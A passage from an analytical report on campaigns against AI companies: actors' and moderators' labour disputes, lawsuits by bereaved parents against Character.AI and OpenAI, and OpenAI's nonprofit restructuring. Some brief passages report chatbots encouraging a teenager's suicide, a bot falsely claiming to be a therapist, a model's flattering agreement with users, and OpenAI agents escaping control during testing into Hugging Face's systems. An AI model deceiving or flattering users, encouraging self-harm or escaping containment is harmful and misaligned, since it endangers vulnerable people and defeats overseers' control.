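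The union's more durable aim is a federal law, the NO FAKES Act. It would give everyone, famous or not, a property right in their voice and appearance. Companies would be liable for making unauthorised digital copies, and platforms for knowingly hosting them, with exceptions for news, parody and criticism. Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*, reported on the union's open letter in June. Two days later the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously sent the bill to the full Senate, according to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had supported the bill since the year before the dispute, so its support was not a concession.

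### Moderators and data labellers in Kenya

Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi, moderated Facebook posts from across Africa between 2019 and 2023. Its staff watched videos of killings and child abuse. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes one moderator, a former university science teacher, who recognised friends in the material within weeks of starting. Sama also worked for OpenAI. TIME reported in January 2023 that Sama's staff had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, for less than $2 an hour, to help train a filter for ChatGPT.

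In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who had worked on products from Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed a union in Nairobi, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Two years later, unions from several countries launched a global alliance of content moderators in the same city. For both, the difficulty is that the technology company sets the budget but a contractor employs the moderators. If the contractor loses the work, the union loses the employer it was trying to bargain with.

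The Kenyan moderators have therefore relied on the courts. Daniel Motaung, a South African who says Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union, sued in 2022. About 185 others sued in March 2023, after Sama stopped doing moderation work and dismissed them. They allege that Majorel, the contractor that took over, refused to hire them. They are seeking $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each.

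Foxglove (2023), a British legal group that supports the moderators, celebrated a "massive victory" that June. A judge had called the redundancies a sham and ordered the companies to keep the moderators' jobs open and pay them until the full hearing. The moderators said the companies never paid them, but DW's *Kenya: Facebook parent Meta not in contempt* reports that another court ruling found no contempt. Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023.

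According to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*, the Court of Appeal in September 2024 rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it had no operations in Kenya and was not the moderators' direct employer. The court also overturned the order to suspend the dismissals and pay salaries. The ruling on jurisdiction is the moderators' main lasting gain, and it could help Kenyans who label data for other AI companies through a contractor.

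Progress since then has been slow. The labour court postponed its rulings in February 2026. That spring, it ordered a Meta director to face cross-examination. This is the only order described in allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama*, though the headline suggests a win. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) reports that the moderators' allegations, including human trafficking and union-busting, were still unproven when the case returned to court on 19 October.

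Sama says it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained counsellors on site. Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports both positions and says that Sama continued to label AI data for Meta after it stopped moderating content. In April 2026 Meta ended a major contract with Sama's Nairobi office, and Sama sent layoff notices to 1,108 people. There is no evidence that Meta was retaliating for the lawsuits, but the layoffs show how much one customer's decision can affect a contractor's staff.

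*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) covers another group's suit. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, demanded compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Such regulation would apply to the whole industry, whereas a court award would compensate only the people who sued.

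### Google's contracted raters

Google pays contractors to supply "raters", who score and correct the answers of AI products such as Gemini. The Nation (2025) reported that one of these contractors, GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Japan's Hitachi, had about 1,400 raters. Some were hired through other staffing agencies and earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. Hundreds lost their jobs in early 2025.

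The Alphabet Workers Union has tried to organise several groups of Google's contract staff, with discouraging results. In 2023 it sought to represent 118 people at Accenture, some of whom worked on the quality of Google's chatbot. In July, before they could vote, more than 70 percent of them were told they would lose their jobs, according to The Star (2023). A team of 58 who worked on YouTube Music for the contractor Cognizant voted unanimously to join the union in spring 2023. On 29 February 2024 one of them was asking Austin's city council for help when a colleague told him that the whole team had just been laid off, according to Fortune (2024). The YouTube Music team were not AI raters, but they worked under the same kind of contract.

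GlobalLogic's raters then protested over low pay and insecure jobs. In August 2025, contractors dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, in at least two rounds, according to Allwork.Space's (2025) summary of a WIRED investigation. Many of the workers believed the dismissals were punishment. The timing is suspicious, but GlobalLogic had been cutting staff earlier in the year, and contractors regularly lose work for commercial reasons.

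Google usually answers that these people work for the contractors. The union argues that Google is a "joint employer", meaning that it has enough control over their work to share the employer's legal duties. The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces American labour law, accepted this for the YouTube Music team, but the workers still lost their jobs. The board's penalties are also small for a company of Google's size. It can order reinstatement and back pay but cannot impose punitive damages or hold executives personally liable, according to a Fortune (2025) report on a complaint that AI contract staff were illegally prevented from discussing pay.

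### Whether raters' conditions affect safety

Raters' judgements help developers decide which answers are accurate and acceptable. If tired or unqualified raters approve dangerous medical advice, a developer could miss the error or even train the model to repeat it. Raters can therefore argue that their working conditions are a public concern.

There is little direct evidence for this. A trainer on the Accenture team told Fortune (2023) that replacing experienced staff with overseas workers rushed through training would do "irrevocable damage" to quality. The trainer was opposing the dismissal of colleagues, and nobody outside the companies could check the prediction.

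TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that GlobalLogic had told raters working on Gemini to stop skipping questions outside their expertise and to score the parts they understood. Google replied that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms and are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. That answers part of the concern about unqualified ratings, but a company that relied on misleading measurements might still think a model safer than it was.

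The claim that better conditions for data workers would make models safer is plausible but so far unproven. Testing it would mean comparing models trained or tested with ratings from rushed raters to models trained or tested with ratings from raters who had enough time, and only the developers have the data to do this well. The case for fair pay and counselling does not depend on the claim.

### A divided labour movement

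American unions broadly agree that workers should have a say in how employers use AI. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's executive director, called collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* makes a similar case, citing union contracts that already limit surveillance or protect jobs, and recommends that Congress make organising easier. Collective bargaining suits actors, whose union negotiates with the studios, but offers less to raters, who first have to establish which company employs them.

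The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, wants guardrails and does not oppose AI itself. Its president, Liz Shuler, describes the movement as "anti-greed". Hsu reports in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that 95 percent of the 1,200 workers the federation surveyed wanted people to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay, and 94 percent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. These concerns are about employers who use AI and have little bearing on whether developers should build more powerful models. The nurses' union has come closer to a safety campaign, arguing that hospital software puts patients in danger. It has persuaded some hospitals to negotiate but has not stopped them from using the software.

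The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has asked its 900,000 members to urge elected officials to oppose any moratorium on data centres. AI companies' building programmes provide work for electricians, plumbers and pipe fitters. Don Slaiman, a political coordinator at the union, rejects the criticism that these jobs are temporary, saying that the union has contracts that run for years and that its members will be upgrading the equipment long after the buildings are finished. He also argues that the public creates the demand for data centres by keeping so many photographs and emails. That may explain ordinary storage, but it does not explain the vast amounts of computing power that developers use to train models.

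By limiting that computing power, a moratorium could slow every large developer at once. To get one, campaigners would have to persuade politicians to overrule a union whose members live and vote near the sites.

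## Bereaved parents and child-safety groups against chatbot companies

Bereaved parents have changed chatbots more than any union has. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI over her son's suicide. Two years later Character.AI no longer let minors chat freely with its bots, ChatGPT had parental controls, and California had passed a law named after another teenager who died. But by 25 October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app company's record of the filings.

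### From private grief to a Senate hearing

Character.AI lets users talk with invented characters, many of them created by other users. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died in February 2024. She learned only afterwards that he had spent months in what she described as a romantic and sexual relationship with a bot. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* recounts her later testimony that the app had no way to alert an adult and that the bot had claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She sued the company, its two founders and Google, which now employs both founders.

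Until then, chatbots for children were in the first of Alexander's stages, the steady state, in which an institution handles its own problems. The company decided how old users had to be and what a bot should do when a child mentioned suicide. According to the complaint, as described in Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*, the app was rated for ages 12 and over before August 2024.

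Matt and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their son Adam had died that April, aged 16, after months of conversation with ChatGPT. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods.

On 16 September 2025 Garcia and Matt Raine testified to a US Senate subcommittee, alongside a Texas mother who withheld her name. CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots* quotes Raine telling the senators that ChatGPT had begun as "a homework helper" and become "a suicide coach". Developers usually describe a chatbot by how capable or engaging it is. The parents talked about it as they would about an adult who wins a child's trust, lies to him and keeps his secrets from his family. This change in description is Alexander's code switch, and people could follow it without understanding language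 models.

Five days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that children use as companions. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's owner and Google's parent company. Companies must answer such an order, but receiving one does not mean they are accused of breaking the law, and their answers go to the commission, not the public.

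After a few deaths, campaign groups helped make the case that chatbots put millions of children at risk. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for families, found that seven in ten teenagers had used companion chatbots. In September 2025, the parents' group ParentsTogether and the Heat Initiative published a test in which adults posing as children talked to Character.AI bots for 50 hours and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. The test showed that the bots would say such things to a child's account, but it could not show how often real children heard them, because the testers chose the bots and steered the conversations.

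### What the companies changed

| Date | Company | Change | What it followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Safety features for teenagers | Garcia's suit in October and a Texas suit that month |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, including linked accounts, blocked hours and alerts about acute distress | The Raine suit in August and the Senate hearing |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | The hearing, the FTC orders, further suits and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
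| January 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction, which guesses from an account's use whether its owner is a minor | A promise OpenAI made on the day of the hearing |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Withdrawal of the GPT-4o model from the consumer app | Suits that blamed the model's eagerness to agree with users |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter guardrails | Florida's suit in June and the progress of a California bill |

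Within a week of the Raine suit, OpenAI promised parental controls, and within about five weeks it had released them. The suit almost certainly set the timetable, although the speed suggests some of the work had begun earlier. The evidence that the families brought about GPT-4o's withdrawal is much weaker. OpenAI had tried to retire the model in early August 2025, before the Raines sued, and brought it back because users complained.

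Character.AI made the largest concession, since its ban ended a whole way of using its product. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the company acknowledged "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should interact with the technology. The company announced the ban a day after senators introduced the bill on AI companions, so it may have been trying to get ahead of a law. Garcia's lawyers later praised its "innovative and decisive steps", but they had just settled with the company, so this is not independent evidence that the steps worked.

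Independent tests are scarce. In October 2025, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler bypassed ChatGPT's parental controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Any control that depends on a child staying in a linked account has this weakness. Age prediction partly addresses it, because it also applies to accounts that no parent has linked. An outsider would need to know users' real ages to measure how often age prediction is wrong, and would have to rely on OpenAI for most of the data.

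### Two bills and two ballot measures

California's first rules came a month after the hearing, when Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. The law requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

Hours later Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that Common Sense Media had written. According to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*, the bill's central rule barred companies from offering a chatbot to minors unless they could ensure that it would not hold sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Newsom worried that this would amount to a ban. He was probably right, since a language model's answers vary and no developer can honestly guarantee what it will never say. Supporters could answer that a company unable to give this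 assurance shouldn't sell chatbots to children.

Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure with similar provisions. In December 2025 OpenAI filed a rival measure that largely restated SB 243. Under the terms of both measures, if voters approved both, the one with more "yes" votes would prevail, so OpenAI's could have defeated Common Sense Media's stricter one. Critics called the move manipulative, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026).

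The two sides merged their measures in January 2026. The joint text required companies to estimate users' ages, commission independent safety audits, stop advertising aimed at children, and prevent bots from simulating romance with a child or claiming to be sentient. Common Sense Media dropped its proposals to ban smartphones in schools and to ban minors from using chatbots capable of erotic talk.

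OpenAI pledged at least $10 million to the campaign. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, argued that the agreement spared voters a choice between confusingly similar measures, as The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot* reported. Steve Padilla, the state senator behind SB 243, called it a breakthrough but thought the legislature should write the rules. He warned that an amendment to the state constitution would be unnecessarily hard to change. Blaze Media's *Why every conservative parent should be watching California right now* attacked the agreement from the right, arguing that the alliance gave OpenAI "moral cover" and that costly rules protect large companies from smaller competitors.

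Both criticisms have some force, but the agreement did not weaken the law that followed. On 10 September 2026, before any measure could reach the voters in November, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, it covers all four subjects in the joint text and adds several protections:

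- By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent can change the limits.
- Operators need a crisis protocol for credible and imminent threats of suicide or self-harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that they must also alert parents to such threats.
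- Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, and a family can sue if a breach of certain rules harms a child.

The law is milder than the bill Newsom vetoed in one important respect, because operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent harmful conduct but need not ensure that it never happens. It also partly meets the objection about competition by exempting companies with annual revenues below $500 million from its audit reporting rules until 2032.

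Most of the duties begin in July 2027, and companies have until January 2029 to complete a first audit, so there will be little outside evidence before then of whether they comply. The law also replaces the rules for minors in SB 243, the campaigners' first legislative victory, with stronger ones. The original rules lasted less than two years.

Alexander's backlash stage overlapped with this regulation. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, argued in the Garcia case that the American constitution must protect what a chatbot writes. Critics quoted by CBN called California's 2026 package of child-safety laws a "First Amendment nightmare". Unlike the newspapers that led the resistance to a statute in the phone-hacking affair, OpenAI publicly backed the child-safety statute while fighting the families in court.

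### Settlements, a bankruptcy and the states

The defendants in Garcia's case asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that product liability law did not apply because the app was not a product, and that the First Amendment protected its output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in it. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the bots' output was speech.

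No higher court reviewed the order. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and four other families on undisclosed terms, and by late October court records showed the final dismissals. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October. The company had once been valued at a billion dollars, but Disney was to buy some of its assets for $20 million, according to WTKS's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). Besides the lawsuits, the company had significant revenue struggles, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

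OpenAI has not settled with the Raines, whose lawsuit is one of twelve ChatGPT cases that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths in the first eight cases, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Parental controls could not have helped the three adults, whose families need changes to how the model behaves.

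More families have sued since. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that has brought many of these cases, announced a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His father, Charbel, said he had lost the chance to talk to his own child because the company may talk to other people's children.

On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, observed in December that the eight states had not waited for federal AI rules. The states relied mainly on existing consumer protection law, which forbids companies to mislead customers. They allege that OpenAI did so by marketing ChatGPT as safe, including to parents, while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions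 and encouraged suicide. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users and that no system can be perfect.

These suits also go well beyond children. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that they cite warnings from whistleblowers, OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and the escape of its agents into Hugging Face's systems. Iowa has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the demands include a restriction on developing models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values. A judge may well find this demand too remote from consumer law, but a campaign that started with one boy and one app now includes a demand usually made by people who fear a catastrophe.

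### Why this route moved companies

People care more easily about a named child with a photograph than about a risk estimate. Politicians of both parties could support Garcia and the Raines without taking a position on AI in general. Democrats and Republicans appeared together when Newsom signed Adam's Law, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans. Their coalition was still much smaller than the one in the 2023 litigation against Meta, which included 42 attorneys general.

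The parents could also sue for damages, which most campaigners against AI companies cannot do. Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, fits chatbots badly because the company's own model writes the words. Suits against social media firms have shown how much such cases can cost a company. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor in 2026, and the judge let the verdict stand in June. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that she distinguished a platform's content from the design of its features. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion and change its products for teenagers to settle with a group of states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

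In the coordinated cases, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", which would put it outside traditional product liability law. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), this argument could decide the cases if the court accepts it.

Discovery, the stage of an American civil suit at which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, matters most in a closed industry. Parents can use it to obtain test results, internal warnings and evidence of arguments about a launch date, which a developer would not otherwise have to show them. Coordinating the cases makes discovery more efficient, because one judge oversees the requests and later families can often use what earlier ones obtained.

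But a settlement can keep the records from the public. Conway's ruling allowed discovery in Garcia's case, and the January 2026 agreement ended the case before a trial could make the documents public. Garcia had every right to settle, and a family should not have to go through a trial for other people's benefit. State suits may reveal more, because states normally publish the terms when they settle.

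Discovery also exposes the families to scrutiny. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. A company accused of causing a suicide has a legitimate reason to ask about other causes, but requests like that may deter other families from suing.

It also helped that the demands were easy to meet. OpenAI could add parental controls and age checks without delaying a new model or losing a large customer. Character.AI gave up more by banning open-ended chat, but no developer has accepted the states' proposed limit on self-improving models, which would interfere with their main research.

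### What the evidence shows about the deaths

According to court documents quoted by Duffy, the bot encouraged Setzer to "come home" to it in the moments before he died. Chat records can show what a bot said and when, but not what would have happened if he had never used the app. Suicide usually has several causes, and Setzer's parents had already hired a therapist for him. His mother's suit blames the bot for his withdrawal from the family, but a defendant could argue that he was already withdrawing and found the bot a comfort.

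OpenAI has made a similar argument about Adam Raine. It told the court that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes a filing in which OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. The claim about earlier suicidal thoughts bears directly on causation, and a jury would have to weigh it against the full record of his chats. The claim about unforeseeable use is much weaker, because OpenAI offered ChatGPT to teenagers as young as 13 and promoted it for schoolwork.

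The Habib complaint addresses this defence in advance, alleging that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that the police found no cause in his family or emotional life. If true, this rules out the most obvious alternative explanations, though investigators can easily miss distress that a teenager has hidden from everyone.

Individual cases are hard to interpret because ChatGPT has so many users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die by suicide whatever ChatGPT answered, and others may be alive because it sent them to a helpline. Lawyers see the conversations that ended in a death, so no one can tell from their files which group is larger.

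Researchers could learn more by comparing similar users before and after a model change, such as the withdrawal of GPT-4o, and linking the results to health records. They would need OpenAI's data and strict privacy safeguards. A jury can find a company liable on less evidence. In California, a family must persuade the jury that a defect in the product was a substantial factor in the death, but not that it was the only cause.

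## The campaign over OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit

Opponents of OpenAI's plan to free its business from a charity's control appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Unlike the Garcia and Raine families, who alleged that a product had harmed their children, they had no injury of their own to sue over. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the charity would keep control, and in October it settled with both states. It also got the ordinary share structure its investors wanted.

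### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company that could take investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had a legal duty to put the mission first. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

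The board used its control in November 2023 to dismiss Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that the company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The new corporation would run all of OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and pay for work in health care, education and science. Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* quotes the company's reason for the change, which was that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The company also had a deadline, because the $6.6 billion that investors had put in that October would become debt if OpenAI did not convert within two years.

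### Why the campaigners went to the attorneys general

A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous to go to court, so the state's attorney general acts for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California's, Rob Bonta, had it because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets in his state. OpenAI could hardly complete the conversion, or satisfy its investors, while either was threatening to sue.

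Under charity law, the campaigners also did not have to prove that any model was dangerous, only that a charity was about to give up something its mission required. They had to show this before the conversion, because the attorneys general supervise the nonprofit's directors but not those of an ordinary company. Under Delaware law, only large shareholders can enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose. Not for Private Gain (2025), a campaign against the conversion by lawyers and former staff, found no reported case in which any had done so.

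### Two coalitions and a dossier

EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of Californian foundations, unions and community groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity. It first wrote to Bonta in January 2025. On 9 April it filed a formal petition, which obliged his office to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The coalition wanted him to establish the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and make OpenAI transfer that value to independent charities. Its demand had a precedent from the 1990s, when Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit business and had to endow two new foundations with about $3 billion.

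Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, told KQED that the coalition did not oppose every conversion and was not judging "the good or bad of AI" (*Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*). OpenAI replied in May 2025 that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*).

The second coalition did oppose the conversion. In April more than 30 people, including ten former OpenAI employees, law professors and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz, signed Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to both attorneys general. They argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control of a leading AI developer, because that control served its mission better than any amount of money. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan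 Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

OpenAI's best argument was that it could not help humanity if it fell behind rivals with simpler structures. The signatories replied that this assumed humanity would be better off if OpenAI got to AGI first, and that OpenAI differed from those rivals mainly in the duty it wanted to drop. Their reply is a good objection to the conversion OpenAI proposed, but it is less convincing on the need for capital, since a charity's control over a company matters little if the company cannot afford to train leading models.

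The two coalitions' aims could have conflicted, because EyesOnOpenAI could have accepted a sale of control at the right price, while the letter's signatories would have rejected any sale.

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, an online collection of documents and press reports about the restructuring, Altman's conduct and directors' possible conflicts of interest. The groups wanted OpenAI to keep its profit caps as well as nonprofit control. Most of the material was already public, so the collection was useful mainly because reporters and officials could find it in one place. It was published after OpenAI made its main concession, so it cannot have caused that concession.

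### What OpenAI conceded

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The *Not for Private Gain* campaigners called this a possible step in the right direction, but said that a director of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against purpose whoever appoints her. If the nonprofit dismissed her for favouring profit, her replacement would have the same duty. They asked for a clause in the company's founding certificate that put the mission first, and for the nonprofit to have the power to remove directors.

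The October settlement met some of these demands. The table compares the safeguards listed in the April letter with those in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement Bonta's office signed with OpenAI.

| Safeguard | December 2024 plan | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit controls the company | Dropped | Kept: the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them |
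| Mission comes before profit | Dropped | Kept for safety and security decisions only |
| Caps on investors' profits | Reportedly dropped | Dropped |
| Majority of independent directors | Not stated | Required, but the company's board decides who counts as independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not stated | Not included |
| Promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI | Not stated | Survives only in the charter that the company must publish |

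Under the new structure the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. Microsoft has roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through the size of its stake.

The clause on safety decisions is the campaigners' clearest gain. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, including prices, advertising and how fast to expand, they can weigh profit as usual. Much will depend on who decides that a question is about safety, because some decisions, such as a launch date, are both commercial and safety matters.

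The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require extra precautions or halt a release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the same papers. These powers predate the settlement, which traces the committee's authority to a board resolution of September 2024. The states protected them by requiring OpenAI to put the committee's approval right in a contract between the nonprofit and the company, and to tell Bonta in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

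Bonta also gained regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit approves a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a move out of California. He can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. The notice gives him time to sue but no veto. The nonprofit's board may also give up its Class N shares, which would end most of its powers. Still, the agreement is more binding than Google's weapons pledge, because neither side can end it alone and a San Francisco court can settle disputes over it.

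### What the campaigners did not get

EyesOnOpenAI got neither an independent charity nor a published valuation. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had told The Markup (2025) that the nonprofit's control was worth at least $30 billion. The nonprofit kept control, so it was no longer due that sum. But investors' profits are no longer capped, and neither state has said what removing the cap was worth.

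A critical Fortune article (2026) said that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. Jennings did hire an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the deal, but her statement gave no figures. California's agreement relied on OpenAI's representation that the terms were fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

Critics also doubted that the nonprofit would use its control. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is a counterexample, although what followed supports Weissman's point. The two boards share most of their members. The settlement requires only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. By contrast, Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters'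 *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the agreement envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee.

There is no public sign so far that the committee has halted anything. OpenAI did pause training and shelve a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in 2026. The explanation in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) comes from Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee may have pressed for the delay in private, or managers may have acted knowing that it could overrule them. Outsiders cannot tell, because the settlement does not require OpenAI to publish the committee's decisions.

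The committee's oversight failed to prevent the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. The attack began in OpenAI's own testing environment, and the committee's remit covers development as well as release, so this was the kind of accident it was meant to stop. In November Bonta sued the company and the foundation. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had engaged constructively with Bonta and that every major laboratory faced the same problem.

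Bonta brought the case under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which he could have used against any developer. His complaint suggests that he had not learned what he needed to know from regular meetings with OpenAI's executives.

In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general to revisit his deal with OpenAI, citing evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The coalition's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026) again called for an independent valuation, this time before OpenAI sells shares to the public. After that sale, any correction would come at the expense of new shareholders, who would fight it.

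### The subpoenas

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a rival, sued it in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI used that case to send subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to groups that had criticised its restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven recipients.

One of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed was Encode, an AI policy group with three staff. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had signed the April letter. He said a sheriff's deputy served him the subpoena at home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and documents about SB 53, which Encode was supporting. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had asked him for, in effect, a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional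 offices.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was behind them. He had some reason to ask, because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the conversion. Both groups denied taking Musk's money. Concern about funding does not explain why OpenAI wanted documents about a state bill or the names of a group's press contacts. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

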